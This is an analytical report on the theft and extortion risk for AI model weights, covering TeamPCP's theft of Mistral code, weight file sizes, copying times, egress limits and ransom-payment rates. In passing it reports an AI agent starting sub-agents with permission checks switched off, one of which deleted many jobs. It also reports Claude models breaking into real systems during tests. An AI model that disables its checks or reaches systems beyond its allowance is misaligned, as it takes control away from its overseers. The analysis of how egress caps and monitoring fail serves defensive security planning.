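Mistral, which develops both open and closed models, lost code to TeamPCP in May. On 11 May the group planted a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, in dozens of packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building web applications. The worm infected a Mistral developer's device and then published altered versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect their software to its models. According to Mistral AI's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the altered JavaScript packages were broken and could not run their malicious code, but the Python package collected credentials. The JavaScript and Python packages were all offline within about three hours.

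Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, having found no impact on its global infrastructure. Its advisory did not mention stolen repositories, but TeamPCP soon advertised some on terms similar to those it set for GitHub's code a few days later. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group offered about 450 repositories, totalling five gigabytes, to a single buyer for $25,000. The price was negotiable, and the group said it would leak everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. It also invited Mistral to bid. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, adds that the group promised to delete the files if Mistral paid the $25,000.

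TeamPCP described the files as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. Its post gave file names but no samples, and Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists two dozen of the names. Some of the files sound valuable, such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "mistral-inference-internal". Others sound like ordinary business, including a customer-care chatbot and a folder that seems to concern a tender from the drug company Pfizer.

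Mistral confirmed that the hackers had briefly compromised a system for managing code, but said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports, citing a Mistral spokesperson, that the hackers sent an extract from one repository as proof, and that it contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. That fits Mistral's account, but one extract can't show what was in the other 449 repositories, and Mistral had good reason to play down the loss.

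On 17 September someone again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reported the next day in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on offer looked a lot like the code from May, which suggests that someone was reselling what had been stolen then.

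Nobody has confirmed that the code was sold. The *May 2026 Dark Web Breach Incident Trend Report* (2026), from the South Korean security firm AhnLab, states that a group had "sold" the repositories of AI companies that month. But it names no buyer or price, and AhnLab warns that it could not verify everything in the report. "Sold" may well mean "put up for sale" here, because AhnLab also writes that the group claimed to have sold the code of development platforms, presumably GitHub, and Lapsus$ was still looking for a buyer for GitHub's code on 13 June.

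The threatened leak probably didn't happen either, because few people would try to charge for the files in September if anyone could have downloaded them since May. TeamPCP may have moved on. KELA found that it posted nothing on its usual forum after 19 May, about when the deadline for Mistral's code expired, and the people who ran the forum quarrelled the next day. A quiet purchase would also explain why no leak followed, but the reappearance of the files suggests that any buyer did not get the exclusive copy TeamPCP had promised.

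### Two employees' devices at OpenAI

The same poisoned TanStack packages also hit OpenAI. According to CNews, the worm compromised the devices of two employees who had access to a limited set of internal code repositories. The attackers obtained credentials for some repositories, but OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had used them in further attacks. The company replaced the affected security certificates, and Mac users had to update OpenAI's applications, which would otherwise eventually stop working. CNews mentions no ransom demand or attempt to sell OpenAI's data.

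This is the closest TeamPCP is known to have come to a frontier developer's own systems, although the group had not chosen OpenAI as a target. Access to an employee's device is a useful step towards stealing model weights, but whether an attacker can go on to take them depends on what the employee is allowed to read, how the developer stores the weights and whether anyone notices a very large transfer. The two employees had limited access to code, and no public account suggests that the attackers got any further.

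A later break-in, in July, took a small team less than three days. Three researchers at Hacktron, an Indian security company, attacked the forum where OpenAI's users discuss its products. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how they used Anthropic's Claude to find and exploit a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs the forum. They could then enter the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees who had connected their accounts to company email. One of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, estimated that he would have needed two to three months without the AI. OpenAI revoked the affected logins after the researchers reported the flaw.

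The Hacktron researchers were honest, but criminals could have done much the same. CBS News argues that if such a small company can hack OpenAI, an enemy state could too. That is true of the forum accounts but less clear for the weights, because an attacker with access to somebody's email is still far from having permission to copy a model.

### What the record shows about weights

A headline about a stolen model doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has taken its weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI incidents, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. In this technique, usually called distillation, a company collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The new model may behave much like the original, but the company never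 holds the original's weights. The entry also covers the code that Anthropic published by accident in March, which was not a theft.

The five gigabytes of Mistral files that TeamPCP offered were too small to include a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) takes up about a terabyte when stored at one byte per parameter, which is two hundred times as much. A small model could fit, but the group had good reason to advertise one if it had it. Mercor produces data for AI developers and would have no obvious reason to store their weights, although the four terabytes from Mercor could hold a large model.

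People have leaked model weights before, notably those of NovelAI's image generator and Meta's LLaMA, but apparently not to extort anyone. In September 2026, CBS News still described the theft of frontier model weights as a long-standing worry among researchers, not as something that had happened.

The lack of reported weight thefts is only moderately reassuring, because the thefts that made money would be the most likely to stay hidden. If a thief published the weights, thousands of people would download them and the developer could hardly deny the theft. If a thief advertised the weights but found no buyer, the advertisement would probably attract attention, as the one for GitHub's code did. But ransoms and private sales would leave as little trace as they do with source code.

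Criminals may also claim to have weights they don't have. A list of file names proves little, and a fraudster could fake a working demonstration by passing the buyer's prompts to the developer's own paid service and sending back the answers. A claim would be credible if the developer confirmed it, or if an independent expert could examine the files and run them offline.

### Ten weeks on weights or ten weeks on easier loot

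TeamPCP poisoned software that thousands of organisations use, then looked at whose credentials it had collected. It did not choose Mercor, Mistral or OpenAI in advance. According to Hartman's summary of an investigation by the security firm Wiz, the group ran the stolen keys through a free tool that checks which still work, and within 24 hours it was exploring the cloud accounts those keys unlocked, listing databases, storage and active programs.

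TeamPCP could leave much of the remaining work to others. *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026), by the security firm Flare, concludes with moderate confidence that TeamPCP supplies access to partners who make money from it. In March the ransomware group Vect announced that it would attack the companies whose credentials TeamPCP had stolen. In May TeamPCP offered to buy access from other hackers or pay them a share of the ransoms and sales. Nolan compares the plan to the 2023 campaign in which the Cl0p gang used one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal from hundreds of organisations at once. The results so far look smaller. Flare cites a count of two victims on Vect's leak site by late April, though other sources put Vect's total at 25.

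A group that works like this has plenty of easy targets, and would have to give some of them up to go after a frontier developer. Whether that makes sense depends on the expected return, which has to allow for thieves who get the files but find nobody to pay. Let p be the chance that the group gets the files out, q the chance that somebody then pays, and M the price. Putting qM in place of V in the earlier formula gives an expected return of

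pqM − C − R.

Suppose a gang of ten people has ten weeks. It can make one determined attempt to steal a developer's weights, or it can use credentials it already holds to extort ten ordinary companies over personal data, one a week. The last column of the table is for a gang that finds weights by accident while exploring someone's cloud account. **All the figures are invented for illustration** except $70,000, which is the middle of the range that the Israeli company's representative described as a usual payment.

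| | Planned attempt on weights | Personal data from an ordinary company | Weights found by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | Ten weeks | One week | One week |
| Chance of getting the files (p) | 2% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that somebody pays (q) | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Price (M) | $10 million | $70,000 | $10 million |
| Cost (C) | $200,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected cost of arrest (R) | $50,000 | $1,600 | $50,000 |
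| Expected return per attempt | −$210,000 | $7,000 | $940,000 |

Ten weeks of ordinary extortion bring in $70,000 on average, while the planned attempt on the weights loses $210,000. The gang also has an 86 percent chance of at least one payment in those ten weeks, compared with a 1 in 250 chance that the attempt on the weights pays anything. A state can fund hundreds of failed attempts, but ten criminals who need an income probably can't.

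The planned attempt would be more profitable than ordinary extortion if the weights were valuable enough or easy enough to steal. With the other figures unchanged, the two are equally profitable at a price of $80 million, a little less than Banerjee's guess at what a state might pay. At the original price of $10 million, they are equally profitable if the chance of getting the files is 16 percent. Nobody outside the developers has good evidence on that chance, and even the developers may not know it.

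Better AI tools could make weights a better target than ordinary companies, but only if they help criminals get past defences that would otherwise have stopped them. If the tools only make the work faster, as they did for Hacktron, the gang can also rob more ordinary companies in the same ten weeks, so the planned attempt gains no obvious advantage.

A gang that finds weights by accident avoids most of the expense of a planned attempt, which goes on reaching the files, and only has to copy them. In the example, it would do better to take the weights than to spend the week on an ordinary company if they fetched more than $670,000. A theft from a frontier developer would certainly attract more investigators than most, but the risk of arrest would have to be enormous to change that. A sensible gang might therefore never set out to steal weights but still take them when it had the chance. For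 groups like TeamPCP, whose malware lands wherever people install it, this kind of theft seems more likely than a planned one.

### Why TeamPCP asked so little for Mistral's code

The example assumes a price of $10 million for weights, but the only price criminals are known to have set for an AI developer's internal files is $25,000. In September investors valued Mistral at $24.7 billion, roughly a million times the asking price. The low price could mean that the code was unimportant, that the group was in a hurry, or that hardly anyone buys such files. Some of these explanations would apply to weights more than others.

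Mistral says the stolen code was unimportant, and the billing code in the extract supports this. Mistral also gives away much of what a rival might want. In October it published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (*Mistral AI publie les poids ouverts de son modèle « Large 4 »*, 2026; Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). By then it had been publishing models for years, so a buyer in May would have been paying mainly for the methods and tools behind them. But this can't fully explain the price. TeamPCP wanted about $56 per repository for Mistral's code and only $13 for GitHub's, which included the source of Copilot, GitHub's popular programming assistant. If importance had set the price, GitHub's code should have cost far more.

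The group seems to have been in a hurry. It gave buyers a week, and one of its members told Yalon that it wanted money as quickly as possible. It was also unusually busy. Between advertising Mistral's code and going silent on 19 May, it ran its competition for other hackers, released the source code of its worm, and put GitHub's repositories up for sale. A group this busy might well accept $25,000 rather than spend a month looking for someone to pay $100,000. But even a hurried seller can get a good price if several buyers bid against each other, so haste explains the low opening price better than the lack of any known buyer.

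The remaining explanation, that there are few buyers, is probably the main one. Sellers advertised GitHub's code in May, June and August, and somebody was offering Mistral's again in September. One forum user quoted by Flare thought TeamPCP was good at stealing but needed Lapsus$ because it had no network of buyers of its own. Neither group is known to have found a buyer, so the rise in the asking price of GitHub's code to $95,000 is at least as likely to reflect the sellers' hopes as the code's perceived value, which is how Flare interprets it.

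If the code was priced low only because it was unimportant, its price has no bearing on what weights would sell for. A shortage of buyers would matter more, because it would also affect weights. Most companies that could use a stolen model would still have the same reasons not to buy one from criminals, and a gang without contacts among the remaining buyers would have trouble finding them, however good the model was. The gang could easily contact the developer, though. TeamPCP gave Mistral the chance to pay $25,000, a very small sum for a company of its size, but Mistral is not known to have paid. Even that may have been too much for code that Mistral considered unimportant, especially if the thieves might keep a copy anyway.

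## Whether criminals could copy out files as large as model weights

The Mistral files that TeamPCP advertised were five gigabytes, about the size of a long high-definition film. The largest AI models are a few hundred times as large, and a thief who reaches their weights still has to move them off the network before anyone intervenes. Size therefore lowers p, the chance that a gang gets the files out, but the effect depends on where the files are and who is watching the connection.

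### How large the files are

A simple multiplication gives the approximate size of a model:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers choose how precisely to store each parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. At 8 bits it takes up 1 terabyte, and at 4 bits half a terabyte. Lower precision makes the model slightly less accurate but cheaper to run.

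Anyone can check the formula against open-weight models, because their files are public. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. A user on Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, commented that the files total 1.54 terabytes and that the model already comes in a 4-bit format. 4o4-ai's *DeepSeek V4* repeats the programmer Simon Willison's figures for two models by another Chinese developer.

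| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.54 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 0.865 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 0.57 TB | 0.28 TB | 0.14 TB | 0.16 TB |

All three are 8 to 13 percent larger than the 4-bit figure, about as expected, since developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a technical summary of the model of that name, only the "experts" have 4-bit weights. These are the many specialised blocks that make up most of the network, and the model uses a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at once. A thief would still need all the parameters, because the next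 token may use different experts.

Mistral's Large 4, with a trillion parameters, should take up between half a terabyte and two terabytes. The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their parameter counts. RAND's assumption that a frontier model takes up terabytes roughly fits the open models, and the argument would change little if a closed model were several times larger than Kimi K3.

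### How long the copying takes

Internet connections are rated in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits. If S is the size of the file in bytes and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second, copying takes

t = 8S / r

seconds. The table applies this to files of several sizes, assuming that the thief has the whole connection and that it never slows down.

| What the thief copies | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
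|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's code, 5 GB | 67 minutes | Under 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 865 GB | 8 days | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |
| A model of 1 TB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3, 1.54 TB | 14 days | 34 hours | 3.4 hours |
| A model of 2 TB | 19 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |

Data centres have connections much faster than 1 Gbit/s, so the size of the weights alone would not stop a thief. Someone with an unrestricted connection could copy a frontier model in an afternoon, but would need to go unnoticed for a week or two if the connection were slow.

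Intruders sometimes go unnoticed for that long. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview.

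At 10 Mbit/s, an intruder could copy about 1.5 terabytes in two weeks. But the contractors could only send prompts, and they used a vendor's platform, not the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic presumably watches those systems more closely. The case is a reason not to assume that a developer will notice an intruder quickly, but it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would notice somebody copying a model.

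An interruption also sets back a weight thief more than other thieves. A gang that loses its connection after copying 400 gigabytes of personal records can still use those records, but a model with only 40 percent of its weights would probably produce nonsense if it ran at all.

### How much criminals have taken

Extortion groups regularly claim to have stolen a terabyte or more. The table covers thefts from 2022 to 2026, most of them described in earlier sections. It separates data the thieves published, which other people can measure, from amounts they only claimed to have stolen.

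| Victim | Volume | Basis for the figure | Copying time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | About 1 TB | Claimed; Nvidia confirmed a theft but no amount | 2.2 hours |
| Samsung, 2022 | About 190 GB | Published by the thieves | 25 minutes |
| Microsoft, 2022 | About 37 GB | Published by the thieves | 5 minutes |
| Insomniac Games, 2023 | About 1.67 TB | Published by the thieves | 3.7 hours |
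| Telus Digital, 2026 | 700 TB to nearly 1,000 TB | Claimed; the company confirmed a breach but no amount | 65 to 93 days |
| Mercor, 2026 | About 4 TB | Claimed; Mercor confirmed a breach but no amount | 9 hours |
| Checkmarx, 2026 | 96 GB | Published by the thieves | 13 minutes |
| Mistral, 2026 | 5 GB | Claimed; Mistral confirmed a brief compromise but disputed its extent | 40 seconds |

The Insomniac theft is the best evidence that criminals can copy out files as large as a frontier model's weights. Rhysida, an extortion group, published slightly more stolen data than Kimi K3's weights would take up.

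The claimed theft from Telus Digital is far larger than the others. Telus Digital, owned by the Canadian telecommunications company Telus, does outsourced work for other businesses, including customer support, content moderation and AI data services. ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026) reports that Telus disclosed the intrusion on 12 March, and that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken at least 700 terabytes and possibly a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). According to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*, the group got in with credentials for Google's cloud service and demanded $65 million.

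Telus has not confirmed either volume, according to VPNCentral's *Telus Digital confirms security incident as ShinyHunters claims massive data theft*. Constantinescu (2026), in *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft*, quotes the company as saying that the intruders reached "a limited number of systems". That is consistent with the claimed volumes, because a few storage systems can hold a great deal of data.

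To copy 700 terabytes in a month, ShinyHunters would have needed an average of about 2.2 Gbit/s. A large cloud service can easily supply that, so the claim is possible, though the group had an obvious interest in making the number frightening. Even if it exaggerated a hundredfold, it took seven terabytes, more than four times the size of Kimi K3.

### Ordinary storage and systems built for weights

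The thieves took these victims' data from code repositories, office systems and cloud storage, which companies set up so that many people can download files from many places. A business that handles video or other companies' customer records routinely moves terabytes, so an intruder with a valid password may look like another employee downloading files. None of the stolen data is known to have come from a system designed to hold model weights.

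A developer copies model weights to the servers that run the model, which can involve very large transfers within its own network or to a partner's data centre. Customers receive only the model's answers, which are tiny by comparison. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send the whole file to an unfamiliar address, so the developer can forbid such transfers, or have them trigger an alarm, without disrupting service to customers.

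The thefts in the table therefore show that extortion groups have the storage, patience and connections to handle terabytes of data, but are poor evidence that the same groups could get a terabyte out of a system built to prevent that.

### What the controls do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the launch of Claude Opus 4, describes the defences behind its ASL-3 standard, more than 100 of them new. Most are ordinary good practice at security-conscious companies. The exception, which Anthropic considered more experimental, is an egress limit that caps how much data may leave the protected systems in a given time.

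With an egress limit, larger weights take longer to steal, which helps the defender. If the cap is r bits per second and the developer needs T seconds to notice and stop a theft, the thief gets at most rT/8 bytes. Suppose the model is one terabyte and the developer needs three days. At 10 Mbit/s the thief gets 324 gigabytes, about a third of the model. At 100 Mbit/s the thief has the whole model after 22 hours, two days before the developer stops the theft. The slower the developer's response, the lower the cap has to be.

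The same cap does little to protect small files. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief could copy out Mistral's five gigabytes of code in a little over an hour, and a list of passwords in less than a second. A developer could therefore lose its source code repeatedly without losing its weights, so a gang's success in stealing code is weak evidence that it could steal a model.

In 2025 Anthropic's egress limits were still preliminary. In its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company expected that "over time" the limits would make it very difficult to copy out the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly. It gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't do the calculation for a real model. Working on the limits had already helped in another way, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

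eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic has since gone further, blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of people with standing access to weights. The strictest measure would be a network with no outside connection. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary, but in the May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

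The other controls mostly make it harder to reach the files in the first place:

- Restricted access. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen password is no longer enough.
- Encryption. Somebody who copies encrypted files without the key gets nothing usable. This mainly protects weights in storage and in transit, because a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model.
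- Approved software only. Employees' computers refuse to run programs that the company has not approved, which Anthropic says blocks less sophisticated malware.
- Reviewed changes. Certain changes to security systems need extra reviewers, which protects the other controls from a careless or dishonest edit.
- Monitoring. Central logs and automatic alerts flag unusual activity, and the company sets out decoys that no honest employee would touch. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included fake model weights.

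Decoys should work particularly well against a group like TeamPCP, which uses stolen keys within hours and copies what looks valuable. Such a group might spend days copying a file of random numbers named like a frontier model while the developer traced the connection.

These controls would also make theft less worthwhile for a gang that finds weights by accident. In the previous section's invented example, if the controls cut the gang's chance of getting the files out from 50 percent to 5 percent, the attempt would still be worth $40,000, compared with $7,000 for a week spent on an ordinary company. The gang would do better to leave the weights alone only if its chance fell to a little over 3 percent.

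But a gang that finds weights by accident has probably found a misplaced copy, such as one forgotten in general cloud storage, where the egress limit may not apply. The developer's best defence against this kind of theft is to know where every copy is. Anthropic restricts which cloud storage locations may hold its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is interprets the company's latest account of its defences.

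### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Extortion groups are among the attackers that Anthropic says it defends against. Its 2025 standard covers criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the weights. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

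The August 2026 report keeps roughly the same boundary. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of unknown flaws. The report lists ten controls on weights, beginning with egress limits and two-person approval. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them without saying which six, which is sensible if the caveats would help a thief. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the six include the egress limit, the control that matters most for a file of this size.

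Anthropic aims only to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and says that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. These are also one developer's judgements about its own security. A gang could instead look for whichever company with a valuable model defends it least.

Monitoring has also had gaps. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The missing records concerned AI agents rather than network traffic, so the incident doesn't show that a terabyte could leave unnoticed, but it does suggest that a developer's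 monitoring may be less complete than the developer describes.

### Insiders, partners and AI tools

The strongest reason to doubt the claim is that it excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines by their access rather than their skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if he has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers an ordinary engineer who can request access, but not a skilled hacker in the accounts department, who would be a basic insider.

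The controls still hinder the engineer. If a theft requires two dishonest employees instead of one, the chance that Nevo's 50 include enough of them falls from almost two thirds to about 26 percent, and the gang has to find both. This optimistically assumes that an honest colleague would always refuse a dishonest request. An egress limit also slows an insider like anyone else, because he has to copy out the same large file.

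Copies held by other companies are a further weakness. Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by Amazon and Google. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that corporate espionage teams at those companies could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. Part of the argument rests on the wording and timing of a published report on data-centre security, not on an inspection. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, approval by several people and audit logs.

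Even if the post is right about Amazon and Google, an extortion group doesn't have the access those companies have and would first have to break in or bribe someone. Smaller and newer providers may be an easier way in. In August 2026, Anthropic expected its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

Partners also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests because a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment gave them internet access they were not supposed to have. No one has reported that the tests exposed any weights. But an egress limit also depends on configuration, and a developer that relies on one has to get it right at every site that holds a copy of the weights.

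AI tools may do the most to blur the line between attackers that Anthropic expects to stop and those it does not. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The report includes only cases that Anthropic caught, which may not be typical, but Hacktron's three-day attack on OpenAI's forum supports the same conclusion. The 2025 standard estimated that about ten non-state groups could build attacks from unknown flaws. If ordinary gangs can now have a model find such flaws for them, that estimate is out of date, and a promise to stop criminals covers fewer of them than it did.

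Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow. Developers are checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder, and both make theft relatively more attractive as a way to get a model without safeguards. This probably matters more to a company that wants to copy Claude's abilities than to an extortion group, which can keep stealing and reselling accounts.

Better AI tools make it faster to find flaws, write malware and explore a network, but not to copy files. At 10 Mbit/s, copying a terabyte takes nine days even for a gang with the best hacking model, which gives the developer time to notice. The developer's own AI tools can help, since watching one connection for an unusual transfer is much easier than finding every flaw in a company's software.

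## Threatening to publish the weights unless the developer pays

The developer is the only possible payer a gang can find without contacts in the criminal market, so the obvious way to make money from stolen weights is data-leak extortion. Thieves have tried this with source code, and no owner is known to have paid. But many companies have paid to keep other kinds of data private, and a developer might have more to lose than they did.

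### How much a payment could be worth

A thief's leverage is the difference that payment makes to the victim's expected loss. Let L be the developer's loss if the weights spread, q0 the chance that they spread if it refuses to pay, and q1 the chance that they spread if it pays. C is what paying costs the developer apart from the ransom itself, such as negotiators, legal risk, damage to its name and the encouragement it gives to the next thief. (These letters are separate from the q and C in the gang's own calculation earlier.)

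Refusing costs the developer q0 × L on average, while paying a ransom P costs q1 × L + C + P. Paying is cheaper only if P is below

L × (q0 − q1) − C.

Suppose publication would cost the developer $500 million (L), or 1 percent of annual sales of $50 billion. Suppose also that paying lowers the chance of publication from 60 percent to 50 percent, and that C is $20 million. The highest sensible payment is then $500 million × 0.1 − $20 million, or $30 million.

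If the gang's promise to delete its copy is worthless, q1 equals q0 and the first term disappears. The developer should then pay nothing, however much it stands to lose. The table keeps C at $20 million and varies the other figures, all of which are invented.

| Loss if the weights spread | Payment changes nothing | Payment cuts the chance by 10 points | Payment cuts the chance by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
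| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 million | Nothing | $30 million | $130 million |
| $5 billion | Nothing | $480 million | $1.48 billion |

L includes only the harm that publication adds. After a theft, the developer has to investigate, rebuild its security and answer questions from the government whether or not it pays, so none of that gives the thief any leverage.

Payment can also benefit the developer if the gang only delays publication. Suppose the chance of publication stays at 60 percent, but payment delays it by six months, and newer models halve the loss by then. The expected loss falls from $300 million to $150 million, and after subtracting C, the developer could sensibly pay up to $130 million. But it would have to believe that the gang would wait six months and wouldn't demand more money in the meantime.

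### How often victims pay for silence

Coveware, a firm that negotiates for extortion victims and manages their recovery, publishes the most useful figures because it separates thefts without encryption from other attacks. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that 15 percent of victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. The share was only 19 percent about a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (2025). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026, which the firm considers ordinary variation.

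Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28 percent of ransomware victims paid in 2025, a record low. It traced about $820 million in payments that year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Such totals usually grow as the company links more accounts to criminals. Its estimate for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million.

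Other counts range from under 10 percent to almost half, mainly because they cover different victims:

| Who counted | Period | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | Its clients, where thieves took data without encrypting it | 15% |
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | All its clients | 19% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Ransomware victims, estimated from traced payments | 28% |
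| S-RM, a consultancy | 2025 | Ransomware victims it helped | 24% |
| Ransomnews, a tracker | January to August 2026 | Victims whose decision became public | Just under 9% |
| Sophos, a security firm | 2026 | Survey of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% |

The overall Coveware figure comes from a Coveware specialist's interview with the Japanese site ASCII.jp. The S-RM figure comes from IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026), the Ransomnews figure from DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026), and the last figure from Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* warns that such figures are not directly comparable.

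Each sample also has its own bias. Coveware's data cover only victims that hire it, three quarters of which have between 11 and 10,000 employees. Companies that refuse at once may never call a negotiator, and very large ones may rely on their own lawyers. Coveware's parent, Veeam, sells backup software, so it has a commercial interest in telling companies they needn't pay. Ransomnews probably undercounts payments badly, because companies announce refusals and hide payments. Sophos asked about encrypted data, where payment can buy a working key.

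The trend also has exceptions. S-RM's 24 percent was up from 14 percent the year before, and 30 percent of its clients with fully working backups still paid. Some may have wanted to recover faster, but others presumably paid to keep their data from being published.

Coveware's 15 to 19 percent is the best starting point for estimating the chance of payment after a theft of weights, because such a theft doesn't have to involve encryption. The 20 percent used in the invented example of a gang with ten weeks to spend was therefore slightly high.

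The record of Cl0p, the gang behind the MOVEit thefts, shows how quickly victims can stop paying to keep stolen data private. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 percent of victims paid in Cl0p's first mass data extortion campaign, in 2021. According to Veeam, close to 20 percent paid in an early 2023 campaign, about 2.5 percent in the MOVEit campaign months later, and none in 2024. But each of these campaigns had hundreds or thousands of victims, many of whom had lost nothing very embarrassing. A developer whose weights were stolen would be the only victim, so the gang could give it full attention.

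Law firms are probably a closer comparison, since secrecy is part of what they sell. In the second quarter of 2026, the Silent Ransom Group stole confidential files from well-known firms and threatened to publish them. It collected a few very large payments, which helped push Coveware's average payment across all cases to $1.88 million, while the median was only $150,000. So some victims pay large sums when the stolen material is sensitive enough. Internal chats leaked from the group a few months later identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases quiet.

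### Technology companies that refused

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support agents to copy customers' personal data. The criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers tricked into sending the criminals money.

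On those figures, a $20 million ransom would have paid for itself if it had cut the loss by 5 to 11 percent. Coinbase evidently doubted that it would, or thought that paying would do more harm in other ways. Much of the loss may also have been impossible to prevent by then, since the criminals had already been using the data for fraud.

That October, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters listed on a leak site about 39 customers of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. The group claimed to hold roughly a billion of the customers' records and asked Salesforce to pay on everyone's behalf. Salesforce told customers that it would not negotiate or pay. After the deadline, the group published data from several of them. Unit 42 (2025), the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes victims in aviation, energy and retail. The thieves had mostly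 deceived the customers' employees rather than broken into Salesforce's own platform, so much of the harm fell on other companies. A developer whose weights were stolen would bear more of the commercial loss than Salesforce did.

Several organisations followed their example in 2026. Three of these refusals bear on weights more than the usual thefts of customer records:

- Stadler Rail, a Swiss maker of trains, lost technical information rather than personal data. It refused the Everest group's demand for 10 million Swiss francs ($12.3 million), according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), and Everest leaked 201 gigabytes.
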